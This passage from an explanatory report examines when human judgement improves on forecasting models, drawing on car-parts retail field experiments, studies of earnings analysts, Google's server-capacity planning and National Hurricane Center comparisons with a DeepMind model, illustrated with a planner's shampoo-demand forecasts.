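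The researchers counted an override as good only if the manager anticipated a change in the model's estimate of the part's chance of selling within three months, according to *AI or human decisions* (2024), an article from AICPA & CIMA, the accountants' association that commissioned the research. This standard tests whether managers noticed changes before the model's estimate reflected them. It doesn't measure how much money the retailer made, and experiments provide better evidence on that.

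### Pressure from shop owners

Some of the retailer's shops are company-owned and others are independently owned. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both. But only 7 per cent of their overrides for company-owned shops were downward, meaning that they didn't stock a part the model recommended, compared with 37 per cent for independent shops.

The managers told the researchers that independent owners worried more about cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. FM magazine reports that the decisions were worse, because managers often left out parts that would probably have sold. The difference between 7 and 37 per cent does not prove this alone, since independent shops may need fewer parts. The conference abstract describes analysts complying with the views of the people who evaluated them at the expense of their own judgement.

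A company also can't identify this problem just by looking for downward changes. In the data that Fildes and colleagues pooled, downward adjustments to demand forecasts typically helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. A planner who cuts a forecast because a customer has cancelled an order is using information, but one who cuts it because the customer complains about carrying too much stock may be passing on a preference.

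But the shop owners who wanted less stock were also a good source of information. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary of the research, reports that specialists whose main job was planning the range made worse decisions than generalists such as sales managers. Access to local knowledge, some of which came from these owners, improved the quality of overrides, while tenure, seniority and competence had no effect. The researchers suggest changing the incentives, for example by selling on consignment, so that an owner pays for a part only once it sells and has less reason to keep it off the shelf.

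The findings are still provisional. Choi (2026) lists the research as a working paper submitted to the *Journal of Accounting Research*, now with a title about franchise agency costs.

### Two experiments with merchants

Two field experiments in car-parts retail measured profit directly. Both studied merchants, the employees who decide which products a retailer carries, but the experiments' average results were opposite.

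*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested merchants' overrides of a retailer's algorithm. The algorithm used local car registries, weather and product histories to forecast demand for each product in each shop, and flagged products for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent.

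Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) describe the second in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. This time, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated the stock. Their adjustments increased profit by 4.92 per cent compared with automation.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decision | The forecast going into the tool |
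| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Growth products | Profit rose | Profit rose and forecast error fell |
| Other products | Profit fell for mature and declining products | Profit rose for established products with high margins, with no clear change for those with low margins |

The experimental results for growth products are consistent. In the *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, the mean squared error for these products was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with the merchants' changes, which is a fall of about 37 per cent in root mean squared error. This estimate is imprecise because only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage, but the effect on profit was much clearer. The effect of merchants' involvement on profit was 0.46 standard deviations higher for growth products than for established ones (standard error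 0.04).

This is the opposite of what happened in the Chinese retail experiment, where full access more than doubled the error for new products. But "growth" and "new" are different categories. A growing part can have years of sales behind it, in which case the model has plenty of history and the uncertainty is about how long the growth will last. A merchant may also know more about a car part whose sales are rising than a forecaster can know about a shampoo that went on sale last month.

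Growth products made up only 3 per cent of the second experiment, so they can't explain why the averages differ. A plausible reason is that merchants could change different things in the two experiments. In 2020 they could override a data-based recommendation to drop a product, and most of them apparently did so too often. In 2025 they could change only the demand estimate, which the algorithm then used to choose the action. This explanation is a guess, because neither experiment randomly assigned merchants to one kind of override or the other.

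The gains in the second experiment were also concentrated. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by gross margin, which is the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin on each unit. The top fifth accounted for 97 per cent of the net benefit of letting merchants adjust. Adjustments reduced profit on products between the tenth and fortieth percentiles. A retailer with a different mix of products could easily get a different average benefit.

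### Why accuracy and profit came apart

For established products, the merchants' changes made almost no difference to overall accuracy, with a mean squared error of 2.25 compared with 2.26 under automation. But error fell by 0.55 in the high-margin half of the range and rose by 0.53 in the low-margin half, although the fall was only marginally significant and the rise could be due to chance. Profit rose by 0.12 standard deviations in the high-margin half and barely changed in the low-margin half.

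Average error counts every product equally, even though errors on some products reduce profit more than others. Suppose a merchant's changes move one forecast three units closer to demand for a part that earns £50, and another three units further from demand for a part that earns £1. The average error stays the same, but if each unit of error means a lost sale, the retailer is £147 better off. Squared error also treats one unit too many and one too few as equally bad, although an extra bulb can stay on the shelf until someone buys it, while a missing one may send the customer to a competitor.

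The merchants changed the forecasts for 82 per cent of established products with high margins and 79 per cent of those with low margins, so they didn't get this result by reserving their overrides for valuable products. Their changes were somewhat larger for high-margin products, averaging 17 per cent against 13. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to motivation, and merchants do seem likely to think harder about parts that bring in most of the money.

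A company should work out what a forecast error costs before deciding whether a planner's changes help. It could reasonably let the planner adjust the forecasts for a few valuable products and automate those for hundreds of cheap ones, even if the uncertainty is the same for both.

### Models that need little history

Newer forecasting software may have weakened part of the case for human judgement on new products. A traditional model has to learn a product's pattern from that product's own sales. A *pretrained* model, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, has already learned from a very large number of other series and can forecast one it wasn't trained on from whatever history is available. Chronos-2 can also use related series and information about the future, such as planned promotions.

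Models of this kind can use some of what a planner knows from similar products. If sales of other shampoos rise for eight weeks after launch and then settle, a model trained on those launches can use that pattern too. In the table at the start of this section, the amount that only the planner knows might then fall from 12 cases to 5. If her noise stayed at 10, her weight would drop from 0.59 to 0.20.

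However, a pretrained model can't use information that nobody has recorded. For a product with no sales, it has very little to work from unless someone specifies which older products are comparable. Choosing those products may be the most useful thing a planner can do for a new launch.

The data in all three car-parts studies are older than these models, so I would not conclude that merchants no longer help with growth products. But the models do make it unsafe to assume that gains measured against an earlier algorithm will persist. For a product with a short history, the planner should therefore have some access, mainly to supply comparisons and facts about the launch. Her company should check the results against a current model.

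### Missing information

When a model lacks information about an event, its errors cluster around particular products, shops or dates and stop when the event ends. If the model forecast 30 cases too low in the two weeks of a promotion but was close in the weeks before and after, the promotion is the likely cause. The planner must be able to name the event before she sees the orders, because almost anyone can find a reason for a miss afterwards.

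If a person knows about an event that the model has no information on, she can use nearly all of her estimate of its effect, but only for the weeks the event affects. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm's prediction should move to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this leads to more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error.

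The second merchant experiment shows how to tell whether people's changes contain enough information to be worth the noise. Let *e* be the model's error (forecast minus actual demand) and *m* the change a merchant makes to the forecast. The variance of the error after the change is

var(e) + var(m) + 2 cov(e, m)

The change adds its own variance, so it reduces the total only if the covariance is negative enough:

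cov(e, m) < −½ var(m)

A negative covariance means that merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. If they get the direction right only slightly more often than not, they may have real private information and still make the forecast worse. Accepting a change in full improves on the model only when the combination formula gives the change a weight of more than one half.

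The merchants passed this test comfortably. Kesavan and colleagues report that their changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the model's errors of −2,065. The variance of the error therefore fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives their changes a weight of 0.87, so shrinking them would have gained the company very little. The average change was only 0.32 units, so the merchants weren't just correcting a constant bias.

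These totals mostly reflect parts stocked in many shops, because those parts have the largest numbers. They also show only that merchants knew something this algorithm missed. Some of that knowledge may have been in data that a better algorithm could use.

### Whether richer data favour people or machines

Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, finds that when forecasting company earnings, missing information matters more in markets where data are plentiful, so people should intervene more there. Ye trained a separate set of machine-learning models for each of 47 stock markets, retraining them every year on the previous five years' data. The study compares each human analyst's earnings forecast with a model's forecast for the same company on the same date. It covers forecasts from 1985 to 2024 made less than a year ahead.

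Analysts' forecasts were usually closer than the model's, and in the United States this was true in roughly 85 to 90 per cent of cases. Analysts beat the model more often in countries with better data services, which Ye measured with a score from 0 to 100. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the analyst's chance of beating the model, so a 20-point difference between two countries corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

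Ye's explanation is that better disclosure gives analysts more to interpret. A company might hold a large cash reserve to buy a competitor or out of caution, and an analyst can form a view of which is more likely from what they know of its managers. Two changes in regulation fit this account. A European reform in 2018 required asset managers to pay separately for research, which cut analysts' pay and coverage, and their advantage over the models shrank. After countries adopted international accounting standards, which made company accounts easier to compare, the models beat analysts less often.

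An earlier draft, Ye's *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* from July 2025, seems to contradict this. Ye wrote there that machine-learning models tend to dominate where information is rich, and that analysts keep an advantage where they can bridge gaps in public information. The November 2025 draft reaches the opposite conclusion. Its result is the one to use because it is more recent, but a reversal within four months is a good reason to treat it as tentative. The drafts also address somewhat different questions. The July draft concentrates on economic shocks and on how much analysts' unrecorded knowledge contributes to their accuracy, while the November draft compares countries within the same year. Even the November draft has a passage suggesting that weak data in emerging economies still favour human judgement.

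A more basic limitation is that Ye gave the models only numbers, such as accounts, share prices and economic indicators. Richer information environments also produce more news and commentary, which only the analysts could read. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from text that a newer model could process. The models were already catching up, as the analysts' chance of beating them fell by about 0.5 percentage points a year in the regression on data services, which covers 2016 to 2022.

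So the planner shouldn't take a large database as evidence that nothing is missing.

### A changed environment

A changed environment looks like missing information at first, because both make the model's predictions consistently too high or consistently too low. But errors from a changed environment continue after any particular event is over, and they usually affect many products at once.

Suppose the model's typical error for a shampoo is 10 cases, and for four weeks in a row its forecasts are too low, by an average of 15. If the errors were independent, the four-week average would have a standard deviation of 10/√4, or 5 cases. A miss of 15 is three times that, which would happen by chance about once in 370 tries. A company that checks 1,000 products every month should therefore expect two or three such misses each month even when nothing has changed. If forty products in the same category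 miss this badly together, chance is a much less likely explanation, and the planner should look for a common cause, such as a new competitor or a rule about ingredients.

At this point the model's data are out of date, so people's forecasts may deserve a large weight for a while. Ye's July draft, which covers more than 200 economic shocks, gives some idea of how long. Analysts had a substantial advantage over the models at the start of a shock because they could draw on information outside the public data. The advantage faded as bias and noise in their forecasts increased. Early in the 2020 pandemic, for example, analysts expected a quick recovery and outperformed the models, but they later became pessimistic and the models overtook them. These findings come from the superseded draft, so they are better used as a warning that the analysts' advantage can fade than as a guide to when it will.

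In laboratory experiments by Kremer and his co-authors, participants reacted too little in unstable environments. A planner who knows that demand has shifted may likewise keep her forecast too close to the old level. She should estimate the new level only from the weeks since the change.

The company can then give her wide access to the affected products, with that access ending on a set date unless someone renews it. Meanwhile, it should retrain the model on data from after the change. Once the retrained model's errors look like random variation under the same checks, she can go back to leaving its forecasts alone.

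## Checking the forecast horizon

Once the planner knows why demand for her shampoo is hard to predict, she still has to decide about the two-week and thirteen-week forecasts separately. Something she knows may help one a lot and the other not at all. In the retail experiment, forecasters with full access helped most with established products at thirteen weeks. Research on company earnings seems to suggest the opposite, because financial analysts do better than statistical models at short horizons and worse at long ones.

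Part of this conflict comes from different uses of "short" and "long". The long horizon in the retail experiment is thirteen weeks, a quarter of the one year that counts as short for the analysts, so both results could be right.

### Company earnings

*Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) measures how the horizon affects analysts by comparing their forecasts of earnings per share with forecasts from machine-learning models. The study covers US companies outside finance that announced annual results between 1990 and 2020. It uses analysts' forecasts for each of the next three years, taking the median of those issued in the 45 days after a company announced its results. The models made their forecasts at the same point, from accounting figures and share prices.

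The analysts were more accurate one year ahead. At two and three years the models were more accurate, and by a wide margin. To explain the reversal, de Silva and Thesmar split the difference into three parts:

analysts' mean squared error = models' mean squared error − information advantage + bias + noise

The *information advantage* is how much the analysts' private information would reduce the error if they used it perfectly. Bias here means all the predictable error in their forecasts, not only a constant tendency to forecast too high. Nobody can observe what analysts know privately, so the split depends on assuming that they make no systematic mistakes in using it. If they overreact to hints from a company's managers, for example, the estimates will be somewhat wrong.

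Analysts' bias and noise both increase strongly with the horizon. At one year they are small compared with the analysts' information advantage. At three years, according to the working paper, bias is more than twice as large as that advantage and noise is 1.5 times as large. If the advantage is 1 unit, the analysts' squared error is therefore at least 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 units higher than the models'.

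In their 2021 working paper, de Silva and Thesmar found that analysts' information advantage was the same at all three horizons, but in the version published in 2024, it decays rapidly as the horizon lengthens. The published result is the one to follow. If analysts still knew as much about year three as about year one, a company could get good long-range forecasts from them by removing their bias and averaging away their noise. If most of their advantage is gone by year three, these corrections will help much less.

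The noise is also surprisingly large for a median of several people's forecasts, since taking the median should cancel some of it. De Silva and Thesmar found that noise shrinks as more analysts cover a company but does not disappear. A planner working alone has no other forecasts to average with her own, so her long-range forecasts could easily be noisier than a group's.

They also tried giving the models the analysts' forecasts as an input. In the working paper, this combination had a mean squared error about 10 per cent lower than the analysts' at short horizons and about 33 per cent lower at longer ones, which reduces the typical error by about 5 per cent and 18 per cent respectively. A company with good analysts would therefore lose little by using their one-year-ahead forecasts unchanged.

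To explain why people's forecasts get noisier as the horizon grows, De Silva and Thesmar propose that forecasters mix the best available forecast with a rough default, based on the latest figure plus some random error, and rely more on the default when the best forecast is less accurate. Under most economic theories of how people form expectations, forecasts would become less noisy at longer horizons, because someone who understands that the distant future is hard to predict should fall back on the long-run average, which contains little noise.

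Suppose a company has just earned $5 a share in an unusually good year. The best forecast is $4 for next year and $3 for the third year, and an analyst's default is $5, give or take $1. With a made-up weight of 10 per cent on the default for next year, the analyst's forecast averages $4.10, which is 10 cents too high, and varies by 10 cents. With a made-up weight of 50 per cent for the third year, it averages $4, which is $1 too high, and varies by 50 cents. The model fits the measured bias and noise, and correctly predicts that analysts disagree more at longer horizons and that their forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile earnings. But de Silva and Thesmar assumed that people lean on the default more when forecasting is harder, rather than deriving this from something more basic.

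This account is hard to reconcile with Revilla and colleagues' explanation for their long-horizon results, that people rely more on the long-run average at long horizons. In the earnings model, the latest figure influences people's forecasts most at the longest horizon. Both could be true of different people, since a forecaster with a year of seasonal sales has a much better long-run average to use than an analyst guessing at a company's profits in three years. The planner can check which describes her by comparing her thirteen-week forecasts with the orders from the week she made them.

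Macroeconomic forecasters also disagree more as the horizon grows, according to a 2010 paper by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann that De Silva and Thesmar cite. Rising noise would produce that pattern, but so would differences in the forecasters' information or theories about the economy. A central bank can't tell from disagreement alone whether its economists improve on their model at any particular horizon.

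### Look-ahead bias in the case for machines

In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) also found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons. They measured bias as the analyst's forecast minus that of a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for earnings one to three quarters and one to two years ahead. One possible reason, which earlier researchers proposed, is that analysts start with high forecasts and lower them as the announcement approaches, so that the company can beat expectations.

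The random forest used the analysts' forecasts as an input, along with company accounts and economic data, and those forecasts were among its most important predictors. So the result supports correcting analysts' forecasts more than it supports replacing them.

Later work contradicts part of the result. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had also reported that investors could profit by trading against the measured biases, and that simpler linear models forecast less well than analysts did. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the trading profit of 1.54 per cent a month to *look-ahead bias*, meaning that information from after the forecast date got into the forecast. When they removed this bias, the profit disappeared. They also found that linear models were just as accurate as the machine-learning ones.

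Look-ahead bias is easy to introduce when testing a forecast with a long horizon. Suppose the planner's company tests how well its model would have forecast thirteen weeks ahead on 1 June last year. The company can train the model only on earlier forecasts whose outcomes were known by 1 June, so those made before the start of March. If it includes forecasts from April, the model learns from orders placed in July. With a two-week horizon, only forecasts from the last two weeks before 1 June must be left out.

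This kind of mistake could make models look best at the horizons where analysts seem worst. That would seriously weaken the earnings evidence, but there are reasons to think the basic pattern is real. Zhang and colleagues' criticism concerns the trading profits and the advantage of machine learning over linear models, and the finding that analysts become more optimistic at long horizons depends on neither. Anyone can check the average optimism by comparing old forecasts with the earnings that companies later announced. De Silva and Thesmar also took the precaution of giving their models the most common accounting items instead of ratios that earlier research had picked out as good predictors, because a forecaster in 1995 would not have known which ratios those were. However, both teams used the same database of analysts' forecasts, so their agreement that bias rises with the horizon is not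 independent confirmation.

### Google's servers and the return on human time

At Google, people improved forecasts at horizons of six months or more. Thomas Olavson led the team that forecasts how much computing capacity the company will need. His *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* describes three attempts to plan the stock of components for new servers. Some of these components took over six months to arrive.

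At first, Google relied on forecasts from the internal customers who would use the machines, such as Search and YouTube. Their forecasts sometimes differed from the finance department's by a factor of two, and nobody reconciled them. The company held excess stock equal to about 30 per cent of the forecast and still ran out of some parts.

The team then removed people from the process altogether and spent several quarters building statistical forecasts for each component. Google never deployed them because they would have tripled its *safety stock*, the extra stock a company holds in case demand is higher than expected.

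Suppose a missing server costs Google 19 times as much as a spare one. The standard rule is to hold enough servers to meet demand with a probability of 19/(19 + 1), or 95 per cent. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the safety stock must be 1.64 times the typical error. Tripling the typical error from 100 servers to 300 therefore triples the safety stock, from about 165 spares to about 490. Google needs to know the size of the error as well as the forecast to decide how many servers to hold.

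Google's demand had jumped in the past when it launched a product or when a customer changed its machines. Customers often knew about these changes in advance, but a model trained only on past demand has to treat the jumps as random and allow for another at any time. Suppose the typical error is 100 servers from ordinary variation and 283 from jumps. The combined typical error is √(100² + 283²), or about 300. If customers announce every jump accurately, the typical error falls to 100 and the company needs only a third of the safety stock.

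In the third attempt, customers proposed a forecast, the team compared it with statistical ones, and customers, finance and operations had to agree on a final version. Any large gap between the customers' number and the statistical one needed an explanation that everyone understood. Safety stock fell to 60% of its original level, the excess stock caused by biased forecasts disappeared, and deliveries were good.

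| | Customers' forecasts | Statistical forecasts | Reviewed combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stock, relative to the original | 1 | 3 (never used) | 0.6 |
| Excess stock from forecast bias | About 30% of forecast | 0 (expected) | 0 |
| Deliveries | Poor | Good (expected) | Good |

The fall from 3 to 0.6 does not isolate the effect of human judgement, because the team rebuilt the statistical forecasts at the same time. The new forecasts predicted the load on each data centre instead of demand for each component, and Olavson reports that this made them more stable. Most customers also turned out to need cover for a narrower range of demand than the automated forecast had assumed. The comparison comes from the team that designed the process, and the figure of 3 is a projection. Still, customers' knowledge of their own launches plausibly explains part of the gain, since data on past demand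 could not include it.

Olavson's general argument is that an hour of a person's time is worth spending on a forecast if it saves more money than it costs. He distinguishes *tactical* forecasts, which companies update often and use for near-term decisions, from *strategic* ones, which have long horizons and drive expensive decisions. People have more time to work on a strategic forecast and can save more money by improving it.

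Suppose the planner spends half an hour reviewing a forecast, at a cost of £20, and reduces the error by 5 cases. An error two weeks ahead costs £2 a case because the warehouse can correct it in the next shipment, so she saves £10, which is less than the review costs. An error thirteen weeks ahead costs £12 a case because the factory has already made the wrong amount, so the same reduction saves £60. But if her changes increase the thirteen-week error by 2 cases, the company loses £24 on top of the cost of her time. Higher error costs therefore justify more review only when the reviewer improves the forecast, because they also make her mistakes more expensive.

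The argument for human involvement therefore depends on stakes, and long horizons matter only because high stakes often come with them. Olavson writes that automation is essential for forecasts that a company updates at least once a day, because people have no time to review them. But hurricane forecasters publish a new forecast every six hours, and people review every one because the stakes are so high.

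### Where the hurricane will go

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. After the season, the center's staff reconstruct what each storm did and measure the forecast errors. For 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind model. This model learned patterns from past weather and storms, whereas traditional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. It produces many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and the figures below are for their average.

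The table gives the average distance in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres) between the forecast and actual positions. A negative difference means DeepMind's error was smaller.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Difference | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | −4% | 18.0 | 18.3 | +2% |
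| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | 27.3 | 27.5 | +1% |
| 36 hours | 41.9 | 34.8 | −17% | 35.2 | 34.5 | −2% |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | 41.1 | 38.7 | −6% |
| 60 hours | 62.2 | 50.8 | −18% | 46.7 | 42.0 | −10% |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | 52.6 | 45.3 | −14% |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | 77.8 | 56.7 | −27% |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | 111.9 | 87.3 | −22% |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was better than the official forecast for up to three days, and the two were about equal at four and five. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model's lead as slight, although it was between 15 and 18 per cent from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equal for the first day and a half, after which the model's lead kept growing. A rule based on the Atlantic results would therefore have had people intervene at the longest lead times, while one based on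 the Pacific results would have excluded them, even though the agency, model and year were the same.

The five-day results come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. The centre issues four forecasts a day, so a ten-day storm provides about 20 that can be checked five days later, and each set could come mostly from three long-lived storms. If a model is wrong about one of them, it will probably be wrong in many consecutive forecasts. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

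Forecast skill can rise with lead time even as errors grow. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error in official forecasts of a storm's position grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. Skill, measured against a simple forecast based on the storm's current movement and past storms' behaviour, rose from 52 per cent at 12 hours to 72 per cent at two days and was still 63 per cent at five. A storm usually keeps moving in much the same way for half a day, so the simple forecast is hard to improve on at 12 hours. By the second day the simple forecast is badly wrong, and knowledge of the surrounding winds helps far more.

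Like the planner, the official forecasters see the models before they decide. They started from several models, so the differences in the table don't measure what people added to DeepMind's forecast. A fairer baseline is HCCA, an older formula that combines models according to their past performance and corrects their biases. The forecasters improved on HCCA at most lead times. In the Atlantic, their track error was 7 per cent lower than HCCA's at three days but 4 per cent higher at five. In the eastern Pacific, it was about 8 per cent lower at both.

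Some of that value may have come from DeepMind's model, which the centre added to some of its combined forecasts only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2025, a forecaster could probably improve on HCCA just by moving towards a good model that it did not yet include. That contribution is real, but it lasts only until HCCA includes the model.

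Preliminary figures for 2026 favour the model more strongly. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 per cent at five days. That figure combines the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and much of the apparent improvement could come from having more Pacific storms in the sample, since DeepMind already led by 22 per cent at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025. The Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane in the whole 2026 season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), while the eastern Pacific alone had 20 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

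According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), the model was still ahead on track forecasts in both oceans by mid-October. Official figures for the season will take longer. The error database on the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page ends with 2025, and the centre did not publish its full report on that season until March 2026.

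### How strong it will be

People did better than DeepMind's model at forecasting a storm's strength. This table gives the average error in forecasts of maximum wind speed for 2025, in knots (one knot is 1.85 kilometres per hour). A positive difference means the model's error was larger.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Difference | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Difference |
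|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | +16% | 5.4 | 6.3 | +17% |
| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | +1% | 7.9 | 8.6 | +9% |
| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | −6% | 10.3 | 11.5 | +12% |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0% | 10.5 | 12.9 | +23% |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | +1% | 14.5 | 15.9 | +10% |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | +7% | 14.2 | 16.7 | +18% |

The Atlantic figures suggest that forecasters have information the models lack, but that it loses most of its value within a day. Dan Brown, who runs the centre's operations, told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track probabilities leave out. Such data should help most with the next few hours. At 12 hours, the official forecast was better than every model in the comparison, but most of that lead was gone by 24 hours. Part of the lead may simply come from newer data.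 Many models finish too late for the forecast they are meant to inform, so the centre adjusts a run from six or twelve hours earlier to match the storm's current position and strength. The model's label in the error tables has the ending the centre uses for these adjusted runs.

In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time. The gap was largest at two and a half days, when DeepMind's error was 27 per cent larger. The forecasters' use of other models explains this advantage better than fresh observations, which would be unlikely to help for so long. HCCA did about as well as the forecasters overall and beat them at 12 and 24 hours. A company with a record like this could get most of the benefit by combining its models well, without asking a person to review the result.

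*Rapid intensification* is the hardest part of the problem. It means that a storm's maximum wind increases by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can turn a moderate threat into a disaster after people have decided not to leave. Cangialosi and colleagues measure success at predicting it with the *critical success index*:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If forecasters predict six of ten rapid intensifications and also predict two that never happen, the index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 2) = 0.5. For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. Their errors in such cases were also lower than the models' at almost every lead time in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, their errors were lower only up to about 36 hours, and some regional models and combinations of models did better at longer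 lead times.

Most of those storms came before the centre used DeepMind's model, so the result does not show that people predict rapid intensification better than that model does. The model was partly responsible for the most famous success of 2025. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that DeepMind's forecasts gave the centre unusual confidence, about three days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly before it reached Jamaica. While Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, the forecasters predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. They had never before made that prediction for a Category 1 storm.

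Forecasters and DeepMind's model contributed different things to the forecast of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the National Hurricane Center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's from the first advisory. Traditional models predicted a track several hundred kilometres too far west. But the centre's director, Michael Brennan, said the official forecast of the storm's strength was 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). He added that the model had done poorly on the track of another storm, Simon. These are single storms, and Wallace Hogsett, then the centre's science officer, warned after Melissa that performance over a whole season matters more.

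People's advantage in forecasting storm strength may not last. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models have persistently underestimated how strong storms will become. Local 10 reports that the paper's correction to the European weather centre's model cut its error in strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting* (2025) explains that Google got better results by training its model on records of how past hurricanes developed. Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its three-day forecasts of tropical storms are now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If so, a rule such as "let people adjust anything beyond 48 hours" could be out of date within a year of being written.

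### Giving up accuracy for consistency

Forecasters may also deliberately issue a less accurate forecast. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. A model can move a storm's predicted path far east in one run and back six hours later. A county that orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again will lose the public's trust, so the centre moves its forecast gradually until it is sure a change is real.

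Suppose a new model run moves the predicted landfall 80 miles east, and forecasters move the official forecast half the remaining distance with each update. If the shift is real, the official forecast is off by 40 miles after the first update, 20 after the second and 10 after the third, while the model was right immediately. If the shift is a fluke and the next run returns to the old position, the official forecast has moved 40 miles unnecessarily instead of 80.

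The right amount of caution depends on the horizon. Four days before landfall, the centre has 16 more forecasts to issue, so it loses little by waiting for another run. Twelve hours before landfall, it has only two left, and people relying on the forecast have almost no time to react to a correction.

In the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025, the official track forecasts at four and five days were more consistent and more accurate than those of HCCA and the main physics-based models. That comparison did not include DeepMind's model. Local 10 reports that on Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much lower average track error than the official forecast, but its forecasts jumped around while the centre nudged its own steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. On other storms the AI models have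 been steadier, and Brennan gave their consistency from run to run as one reason for relying on them for Isaias.

So the official forecast may do worse on track partly because it is kept steadier. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and average error can't show it because it doesn't measure consistency. The planner also has to choose between accuracy and steadiness, on a smaller scale. Her factory may be better off with a slightly less accurate thirteen-week forecast that doesn't change every Monday, while her warehouse can respond to a new two-week forecast without much trouble. If she holds back a change for this reason, she should record it as a decision about cost, because otherwise it will look like bad judgement when the company measures her errors.

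### How long private information lasts

The evidence does not support a fixed rule for how much to involve people at short or long horizons. In earnings forecasts, people lose their advantage as the horizon grows. At Google, customers knew about launches months before the data showed them. For hurricanes, the pattern depends on the ocean and on whether forecasters are predicting the storm's position or its strength. Even within the Dutch pharmaceutical company that Franses and Legerstee studied, the best weight for the expert's forecast rose with the horizon in one country and fell in another.

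A more useful test is to ask what the person knows that the model's data do not contain, and when it will start and stop affecting the outcome. Some knowledge is about the present and loses value quickly, like an aircraft's measurements of a storm. Some concerns a particular date, and some describes a lasting condition, such as a customer's preferences.

The next table lists three things the planner might know about her shampoo. When each is most useful, the model's forecast would typically be off by 12 cases without it. The first loses half its value every 4 weeks and the second every 26 weeks, while the third matters only in week 13. The weights come from the combination formula, with a typical judgement noise of 6 cases. The last column raises the noise at 13 weeks to 12 cases, because her judgement may get noisier at longer horizons, as the analysts' did.

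| What the planner knows | Value at two weeks (cases) | Weight | Value at thirteen weeks (cases) | Weight | Weight with more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is refilling its shelves after a late delivery | 8.5 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The shop's new buyer prefers larger orders | 11.4 | 0.78 | 8.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| There will be a promotion in week thirteen | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

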